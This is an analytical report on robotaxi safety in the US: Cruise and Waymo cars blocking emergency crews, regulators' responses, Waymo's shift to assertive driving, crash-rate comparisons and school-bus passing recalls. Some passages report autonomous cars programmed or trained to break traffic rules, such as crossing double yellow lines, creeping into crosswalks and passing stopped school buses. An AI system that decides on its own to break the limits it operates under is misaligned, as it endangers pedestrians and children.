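City officials protested, citing blocked traffic and emergency crews. They wanted the California Public Utilities Commission to keep driverless service out of downtown and away from peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in steps. According to the commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), its staff found that these were not proper grounds for a protest under its rules, partly because a protest could not rest on policy objections alone. The staff reviewed Cruise's application mainly for whether it was complete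 and whether its passenger safety plan was reasonable. The complaint about blocked fire engines was largely outside the scope of that review because the danger is mostly to people outside the car.

Cruise argued that its cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV and that the city had the power to enforce traffic law. Under the law at the time, though, San Francisco could ticket a driverless car for a parking violation but not for failing to yield, because there was no driver to receive the ticket. The DMV could suspend a permit, but it told The San Francisco Standard (2023) that this required "an unreasonable risk to public safety." The fire department had no power over the companies.

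On 10 August 2023, after more than five hours of public comment, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's request by three votes to one. It also approved paid driverless rides for Waymo in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Shiroma voted against both. According to Consumer Watchdog, she called the decision "premature" because the companies had yet to explain their unexpected stops. The majority included John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise.

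The city's campaign had won a two-month delay and an acknowledgement that its concerns were real, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). The commission promised to address them in later rules, but the permissions it granted that day included no limit on blocking emergency crews.

### A collision and a smaller fleet

The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district. The company said a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network, which its staff needed to guide the cars. If a fleet depends on remote assistance, an overloaded network can therefore stop its cars in many places at once. A disaster that sends out every fire engine in the city may well overload the network too.

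On the night of 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine. The engine was going through a red light on its way to an emergency. Cruise said the car identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view, but had trouble predicting its path because the engine was in the oncoming lane to get around traffic. The car braked too late, and the passenger was injured.

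The day after the crash, which injured a passenger, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. The new limits were 50 cars by day and 150 at night, according to The Frisc. Months of reports about blocked fire engines had not led to a cut. The DMV may have wanted firmer evidence of danger than those reports provided, but they described much the same problem. In June, a Cruise car had entered an intersection and stopped only a few feet from a ladder truck that was crossing on a red light with its emergency lights on.

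### Why Cruise lost its permits

Cruise lost its permits over a different crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

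The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

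The DMV's stated grounds for the suspension did not include the fire department's reports, although the suspension is sometimes described as the end of the department's long complaint. On the day of the suspension, fire officials were still presenting their experience with driverless cars at a hearing of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

Fire crews complained of cars that failed to move out of their way. On 2 October, a Cruise car made nearly the opposite mistake by pulling over while a person was underneath it. Pulling over is normally a better way to reach a minimal risk condition than stopping in traffic, as long as the software has correctly determined that nobody is under the car. A developer who responds to blocked fire engines by making cars move aside more readily has to make sure they don't do so when someone is underneath.

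Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and never resumed paid rides in San Francisco. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case and $112,500 to the utilities commission, all for giving incomplete accounts of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

Robotaxis continued to block emergency crews after Cruise was gone, because Waymo kept growing. In March 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's cars were getting worse. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, described "backsliding of some things that had improved upon", according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* by WIRED, which obtained a recording.

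The same month, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting outside a bar in Austin. Officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that crews had resolved the problem quickly and that it did not significantly affect patient care. In late May, another Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading for a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to Shepardson. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found disruptions to emergency work.

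These cases don't establish that the cars had become worse per mile. Waymo was driving far more than it had in 2023, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car improved. Carroll's complaint is stronger evidence because she described faults that had improved and then returned, but the officials were giving their impressions rather than measured rates.

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison did not name a company or give the number of incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) considered Waymo the obvious target because it had driverless cars in 11 US cities. Waymo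 declined to comment.

Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use similar language for a car that is unsafe even though nothing in it has broken, because its designers specified too little or its sensors and software don't perform well enough. The term fits a robotaxi that follows its software correctly and stops in front of an ambulance. Fire engines and ambulances are on the road every day in a large city, and Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes were "edge cases", the rare situations that developers often plan to deal with later.

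But he did not call the problem a defect. NHTSA can order a recall only for a safety defect or a breach of a federal safety standard, and no such standard yet covers how a car drives. The agency could probably have opened a defect investigation without waiting for an injury, but it had not done so when the letter went out, according to Axios. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the letter as a call to action that set no binding rule or performance standard.

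Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions, which could mean either holding the meetings by then or only setting their dates. A week after the letter, he said the meetings would happen in the coming weeks, according to Transport Topics (2026). As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published an account of the meetings, any commitments from the companies or a deadline for fixing the problem. NHTSA had warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to act, but it has apparently announced no defect investigation into the blocking of emergency crews.

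The letter may still have had some effect in private. Companies often change their software before NHTSA opens a case, and a public warning from the agency's head gives them a reason to do so sooner. But without figures on how often the cars obstruct emergency crews, outsiders can't tell whether the letter worked.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's rules already set more specific duties, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a week before Morrison's letter. According to the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must give emergency workers a two-way link and respond on it within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also mark out an area electronically and order companies to keep their cars out of it. After receiving this order, called an emergency geofencing directive, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet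 to leave.

The 30-second rule would have helped in many of the San Francisco incidents. In one, a firefighter knocked on a Cruise car's window and waited several minutes for it to roll down. In March 2023 a battalion chief knocked repeatedly on a Waymo and got no answer. But a prompt answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. On Roanoke Street the crew reached a remote worker who understood the request. In May 2023 a Waymo employee told a ladder crew that neither the company nor the firefighters could move the car blocking them, so the crew had to drive around the block.

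The new rules partly address that problem by requiring companies to give emergency workers access to a manual override. In April 2023, firefighters found a Waymo blocking a narrow street with a passenger asleep inside. They woke him and he left, but the company refused to let them drive the car out of the way. An override could have saved them the wait for a technician, although using one still takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

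The two-minute rule works best for cars that are still moving. At 20 mph, a robotaxi covers about two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, enough to get clear of a fire that has closed a few blocks. An order to leave does much less for a car that has already stopped because its software can't find a path. Someone also has to issue the order, and the first crew at a fire will be busy fighting it. The rule would probably have kept robotaxis away from the fallen wires on Clay Street, where crews had closed the road well before the cars arrived. It would not have helped Engine 2, which was blocked inside its station, or an engine that met a robotaxi on the way to a call.

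The state also now requires companies to report when their cars become immobilised, information that San Francisco sought without success in 2023. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation without suspending its whole permit, and police can send a notice of noncompliance when a car fails to yield.

As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have published response times under the 30-second rule or the number of geofencing directives officials have issued. Incidents have continued. In November, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). To judge the rules, the public would need the immobilisation reports matched with the fire department's own log, so that the count includes a car that blocks an engine for six minutes and then drives away.

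## Waymo's turn to assertive driving

Before 2025, people in San Francisco often complained that Waymo's cars were too timid. The cars let others go first at four-way stops and waited behind double-parked vans that a taxi driver would have gone around. During 2025, residents noticed the cars driving more like human drivers. Waymo confirmed that it had deliberately made them more assertive, though it does not appear to have published a list of the changes.

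The San Francisco Chronicle reported the shift in June 2025, after a ride with William Riggs, a University of San Francisco engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behavior. According to SFist's summary, Riggs described "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". In one case, a car started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. WDEF's summary, *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, says only that the car crept forward before the person had crossed.

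That December, the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described bolder driving by the cars. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel. Another Waymo left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, and a resident heard from a friend about one that rolled through a stop.

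### Lawful, doubtful and illegal

These behaviours differ a good deal in how legal they are and in how well anyone has documented them.

| Behaviour | Evidence | California law | Did Waymo intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking its own turn at a four-way stop | Bindley's reporting | Lawful | Yes, in general terms |
| Rolling before a pedestrian has left the crosswalk | Riggs, and a pedestrian | Doubtful | Probably |
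| Leaving a four-way stop alongside the next car | Bindley's reporting | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Changing lanes in a tunnel | A driver behind | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo's own account | Illegal, though permit rules allow for it where safety requires it | Yes |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley's reporting | Illegal if it could affect another vehicle | Unknown |
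| Rolling through a stop sign | Second-hand | Illegal | Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully |
| Making a U-turn despite a sign | Two police officers | Illegal | Probably not |

SFist says that starting to move before a pedestrian has finished crossing is technically against the rules, but the law is less clear. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but doesn't say they must stay stopped until the pedestrian reaches the far kerb. A car has arguably yielded if it lets someone pass in front of it and then pulls away behind them, but arguably not if it creeps toward someone still in its path. The two summaries of the Chronicle's article are consistent with either.

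Starting early saves a few seconds, since a pedestrian who has passed the car but has four metres left to walk will take about three seconds to reach the kerb. The main physical danger is that the pedestrian turns back or someone else follows. At such low speeds, a car that reacts in half a second can stop within about a metre, so serious injury is unlikely if the software detects the person. The early start can still frighten pedestrians. Marc Schreiber, who was on foot when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front, told Bindley that he "was taken off guard".

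Whether the car broke a traffic rule in the tunnel depends on the lane markings and the gaps between the cars, and the driver's account gives neither. The stop-sign report is the weakest, because it reached the Journal through a friend of the person quoted and a slow creep is easy to misjudge by eye. Later retellings added to the list. Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* attributes "running red lights" to the Journal, whose article does not mention it.

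The list doesn't include speeding, the one violation that Google deliberately programmed into its early cars. Waymo says in the explanations published with its crash figures that its software is "designed to follow the speed limit". Its assertive cars may therefore be stricter about speed than Google's were in 2014, and much stricter than a Tesla in Mad Max mode.

Nor were the cars always timid before 2025. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, repeatedly took one step off the kerb at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether Waymos would stop. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that he recorded more than a dozen that did not. Waymo answered that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them were not yielding either, according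 to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*

There is a safety argument for that last point, because a car that stops while the next lane keeps moving can draw a pedestrian into the path of a driver who cannot see them. But it also means that whether a Waymo yields depends partly on whether nearby drivers obey the law. This is one of the company's clearest statements that its cars adjust to human behaviour, and it came about six months before anyone wrote about a new driving style.

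### "Confidently assertive"

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, with its busy streets, and said that overly passive cars become disruptive.

The complaint about passive cars is reasonable. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, stopped taking Waymos downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Other drivers also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. An Austin woman quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* says she goes first at stop signs even when the Waymo got there before her, because she knows it will wait. Google's engineers ran into the same problem at a four-way stop in 2009.

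David Margines, another product director, gave the Chronicle a different reason, saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and does what people expect other humans on the road to do. According to SFist, which said it had not seen the data, Margines said Waymo's data showed that driving more like humans had made its cars safer.

Waymo had already developed the idea at length. A few months before the Chronicle's report, *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers and collaborators, proposed the term "Drivership" for good driving by both people and software. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) bases the concept on "the mutual expectations we have of one another on the roadway".

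An expectation, however, can be a prediction or a standard. People predict that most drivers will roll through an empty stop sign, but many of the same people think drivers ought to stop, and a car can't meet both expectations. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one specialist thought automated cars should follow rules as people understand and apply them in everyday traffic. Another thought a car should stop at a red light even with no hazard in sight, as a mark of integrity. Waymo's stated policy on stop signs follows what people think drivers should do, while its policy on double yellow lines follows what people predict drivers will do.

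That policy is the best-documented case of intended lawbreaking. Ludwick said the cars are "designed to respect the rules of the road" but that rules can conflict. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they also should not obstruct traffic. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go around it, and according to the article, Waymos now do the same.

This is a fair description of city driving, but the legal conflict is weaker than Ludwick suggests. California's ban on blocking traffic makes an exception for drivers who are slow because another law requires it, so a car that waits behind the truck obstructing the street breaks neither rule. Waymo has a stronger argument under the safety exception in the state's permit rules. Going around a truck might qualify if the queue behind it blocks an intersection or a fire engine, but probably not if the only gain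 is that a passenger arrives three minutes sooner.

Bindley later told NPR that Waymo was clear it did not intend its cars to bend rules, according to WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* The company had intended them to drive assertively. Those two positions are consistent only if crossing the line counts as respecting the rules as a whole.

Outsiders have to infer the intent behind most of the other behaviours from what they saw. The U-turn looks like a failure, since a missed sign explains it and an operator apologised to the police over the car's speaker. The missing signal could be a failure or a habit learned from people, who often don't signal. The early start at the crosswalk fits what Margines described and probably reflects a changed threshold, but nobody outside the company has seen it. Wilkins mentions a dog and a cat that Waymos had hit when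 discussing the new style, but neither case comes with evidence that the same car would have avoided the animal a year earlier.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo (2026) announced its latest crash comparison on 24 September 2026. It covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with an estimate of what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

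- 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death
- 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury
- 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle
- 93 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 86 percent fewer that injured a cyclist

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with an estimate of about 1,024 for human drivers. Waymo's total includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

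The method has three main steps. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. It counts human crashes using police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways. Then it weights the human figures by neighbourhood, so that a robotaxi fleet that works mostly downtown is compared with people driving downtown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies this method to the first 56.7 million miles.

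Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half, because people don't report about 32 percent of these crashes to the police. This adjustment is the easiest part of the method to dispute, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers counted only crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. For injury crashes, the rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's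 figure.

Results varied more by city. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The IIHS total includes minor collisions, so the two figures suggest that Waymo's cars in San Francisco avoided serious crashes much better than minor ones. In Austin, their crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', based on a small sample.

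Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that robotaxis' injury figures are low partly because the cars often drive with nobody inside. Someone was injured in 28 percent of fairly serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies between 2021 and 2024, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes among human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with a passenger, the share rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

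Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone, inside the car or out, and that airbags inflate whether or not the seat is occupied. Since airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the difference. This seems right, because Jang's finding concerns how bad a crash is once it happens, and most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes.

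Another objection is that a robotaxi should match a careful professional rather than the average driver, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* illustrates this with a crash in which a Waymo braked for a child faster than a typical person could have. On Koopman's view, a prudent driver would have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Society already holds bus and taxi drivers to that standard. Waymo defends its assertive driving by pointing to what other drivers do, and that defense is weaker if the cars should be compared with careful professionals.

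Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These objections don't overturn the main result that, in the places and over the miles they have driven so far, Waymo's cars have crashed and injured people far less often than human drivers do.

### Why the totals can't settle the question of style

The evidence that Waymos are safer than people doesn't show whether assertive Waymos are safer than timid ones. The IIHS study's data end in 2024, before the reported change, and Waymo's own totals combine all miles driven since the driverless service began, across every version of the software.

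Suppose the new style raised the rate of injury crashes by 20 percent, but only over the roughly 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 crashes per million miles to 0.72, and the headline reduction would fall from 82 percent to 81. Hardly anyone would notice that change, or an improvement of the same size, although a 20 percent rise would mean about 13 more injury crashes every six months.

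Subtracting Waymo's totals up to December 2025 from its latest ones gives a rough view of the first half of 2026 alone.

| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 61 (0.61) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28) | 32 (0.32) |
| Crashes injuring a pedestrian | 5 | 2 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

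The second column includes all the miles from Atlanta, some of which date from 2025, and police reports on serious injuries may still be arriving. Injury crashes became a little rarer and airbag crashes a little more common, but both changes could be due to chance. The two pedestrian injuries are mildly reassuring about crosswalks, since human drivers would be expected to cause about 27 over the same distance.

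Such figures are easy to misread, as in San Francisco, where people noticed the new style. Waymo's injury rate in the Bay Area fell from 0.77 per million miles to 0.48, but almost all of the apparent improvement came from where the cars were driving. The human estimate for the same miles also fell, from about 7.5 to 5.3, probably because Waymo was expanding into places where everybody crashes less. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers before and 91 percent fewer after.

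The comparison also starts too late. By December 2025 the cars had been driving more assertively for at least six months, so both columns include the new style. A better test would compare 2024 with 2026, but Waymo's way of counting seems to have changed in between. An example in its published explanations gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a distance it had reached by about March 2025. Taken at face value, this means the rate fell by 70 percent over the rest of 2025 and then more than doubled. A change in definitions is a likelier explanation than such large changes in the cars within nine months. Waymo (2025) publishes notes on each release with links to the older data, so a researcher could recount every crash under one definition.

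### What data by software version would show

A recount would still compare time periods in which other things changed along with the driving style, including the cities, the hardware and the size of the fleet. To isolate the effect of the software, a researcher would need crash counts and mileage for each version, broken down by city and type of street.

The public data fall well short of this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers should price robotaxi coverage, examined 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo updates its software regularly, but the reports named only three versions and gave no mileage for any of them. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk being insured. An insurer who sees only fleet totals is pricing a mixture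 of older and newer software versions.

Waymo says it pools data from its releases because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. This is correct for serious outcomes. A researcher would need about 640 million miles on each of two versions to have a good chance of detecting a 20 percent rise in injury crashes, and driving those miles would take the fleet more than six years at its early 2026 pace. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 35 million miles on each version.

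Minor crashes are more common, at 5.6 per million miles in Jang's data. Detecting a 20 percent change in their rate would take about 77 million miles on each version, or nine months of driving for both combined. Waymo could learn faster from events that never become crashes, such as hard braking, or pedestrians stepping back when a car begins to roll. It could also run the old and new software on the same streets in the same weeks, assigning a version to each car at random. This would remove the differences in place and season that distort a comparison over time.

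Waymo may well have compared its more assertive software with earlier versions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company checks its software against twelve acceptance criteria, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how it decides that a release is ready. Margines said the new behaviours made the cars safer, which implies that someone compared the versions. The claim is plausible, but Waymo has not included such a comparison on the page with its other safety results.

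If assertive driving does improve safety, the effect is likely to show up in rear-end crashes, because hesitant driving makes them more likely, as it seemed to with Google's early cars. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes and are among the types in which Waymo has improved least on human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Human drivers do each equally often. The low figure is mostly due to the cars' better driving, but Jang points out that abrupt braking could make it misleadingly low by increasing the number of times they are hit.

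The recent figures favor Waymo. Up to December 2025, its cars had 44 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and in the following six months they had 54 percent fewer. But the 54 percent figure is based on just 31 crashes, compared with the 37 expected from the earlier ratio.

Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said the present reporting system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

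### What the public accepted

Waymo gave about 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, up from 10,000 in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By mid-2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in 11 US cities, according to NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. Much of that growth came from new cities and more cars, so it is weak evidence of whether riders liked the more assertive style. It does suggest that the style didn't put many of them off. The quicker trips benefit riders but not pedestrians in the crosswalk.

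Residents had mixed opinions. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though she sometimes thinks "that was really close". Schreiber preferred them when they followed traffic law strictly. In a thread on the forum Tildes titled *Waymos are getting more assertive*, someone who drives on the west side of San Francisco every day called the cars "Not aggressive but assertive" and would still rather share the road with them than with human drivers.

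The older complaint also persisted. In the spring of 2026, Axios asked San Francisco readers for their Waymo stories, and one described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and caused traffic jams (*What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026). Because these readers chose to write in, their replies can't show how common either view is.

Polls give a better idea of general attitudes. The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 13 percent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year before, while about six in ten were afraid to. Attitudes were much more favourable in San Francisco, where people see the cars daily. In a July 2025 poll by GrowSF, a local political group that favours the technology, 67 percent of voters supported robotaxis in the city, up from 44 percent in 2023. The cars became more assertive during that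 period, but Cruise also left and residents had two years to get used to robotaxis. Both polls covered self-driving cars in general, and someone who supports robotaxis may still object to one that crosses a double yellow line.

Psychologists have come closer to answering that question by describing the same event to different people and varying only who was driving. In 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that participants judged the same crash to be more severe when it involved a self-driving car than when it involved a human driver. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later ran three experiments about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants were still more willing to hold the car's maker liable than to blame a human driver in the same position, because they found it easier to imagine what the automated car might have done differently.

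Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a person and an automated system shared control of a car and both made a mistake, participants blamed the automated system less than the person. This finding applies more to a supervised Tesla than to a Waymo, which has no human driver to share the blame.

All three teams studied crashes, but most of what people noticed in San Francisco did not end in one. Cossette Drossler, the resident who passed on the story about the rolling stop, does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on a quiet street with nobody around. She makes rolling stops herself, but "only if it's safe", she told Bindley, and she does not entirely trust the car to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

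## Waymo at school buses and closed roads

Unlike rolling stops, passing a school bus while children are getting off has almost no defenders. When a US school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Drivers in Texas must stop for these signals and stay stopped, and on an undivided road this applies to traffic in both directions. Waymo has never claimed an exception to this rule, or to the signs and cones that close a road. Its cars broke both kinds of rule repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, in some cases after the company thought it had fixed the problem. Officials took stronger action against Waymo than they had against any developer that planned to break the law.

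### The count in Austin

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its stop arm out while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency wanted to examine how Waymo had designed its cars to comply with school-bus laws and to look for similar incidents, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

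Most of the publicly known incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where cameras on the school district's buses film drivers who pass illegally. In November the district wrote to Waymo about 19 of them. It had video of 20 by early December, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, and had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded another six, and Austin issued many $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that draws on Reuters' reporting. Tickets for all 23 Austin incidents would have totaled $6,900.

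This is better evidence than most reports of robotaxis breaking traffic rules, because the district had the passes on video. But the district's count doesn't show how often Waymos stopped properly, and districts without cameras may have missed similar violations.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Five of the 19 passes had happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for the fix.

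Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company announced it on 5 December but declined the district's request to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed to the cars' low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that their behaviour around buses "should be better".

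### Getting out of the bus's way

The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features are sensible, given the earlier trouble with fire engines in San Francisco.

In August 2025 Waymo released a new software version with a different method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. Some cars running it stopped or began slowing to a stop for a school bus, then calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. They drove on to clear its path while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

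These cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly. The software then made a wrong prediction, in some cases that a bus stopped to load children was waiting to move. The cars broke the law because the software gave moving out of the way priority over staying put for the signals. With the opposite priority, a car could have made the same wrong prediction and stayed where it was. Waymo's update makes roughly this change, since the software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. The company does not say whether it used a strict ranking or changed a weight.

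Waymo's account describes a plain failure. The company chose to build the feature but had nothing to gain from its cars passing school buses. The cars probably did not learn the behaviour from human drivers, because it arrived with one software release, and people who pass school buses are usually in a hurry rather than trying to help the bus. The August release came out while Waymo was making its cars "confidently assertive", and a reluctance to hold others up fits that aim, but Waymo has not linked the two.

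The first event Waymo attributes to the fault took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. In October, engineers noticed that such passes were becoming more frequent and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent update outside the normal release schedule on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took eight weeks from the first event, which is fairly quick. Waymo had not chosen to break the law, but once it knew about the fault, it accepted the risk of further violations by letting the cars keep driving near school buses until the update was ready. It knows of 12 tickets connected with the fault, the last of them from 14 November.

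The fault does not seem to explain every case. FOX 7 Austin reported that the district counted passes starting in the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo's first known event. The five passes that followed Waymo's assurance to the district are easier to explain, because some may have occurred during the 12 days when part of the fleet still lacked the update.

Waymo added in the recall report that no collision had resulted, and that the cars' sensors for avoiding pedestrians were working normally as they drove past. This is less reassuring at a school bus than elsewhere, because the bus can hide a child from every sensor on the car. Suppose a Waymo passes a bus at 15 mph on a narrow street, and a child runs out from in front of the bus, 1.5 metres from the car's path. Running at 3 metres per second, the child reaches that path in half a second, about the time the car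 needs to begin braking.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. By then Waymo had installed its fix on every affected car, but Austin was still recording violations. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, but it cannot order a recall.

The NTSB examined one incident from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its preliminary findings describe a clear, dry morning on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

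The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The software evidently could not identify the signals with enough confidence to act alone, and the human agent it consulted misread them. Waymo's recall had addressed a different failure, in which a car moved to get out of the way. Changing the order of the software's priorities, as the recall did, could not have corrected the agent's wrong answer about the lights. The car's behavior also does not look like a habit learned from other drivers, since it stayed put while four of them went by and moved only after the agent replied.

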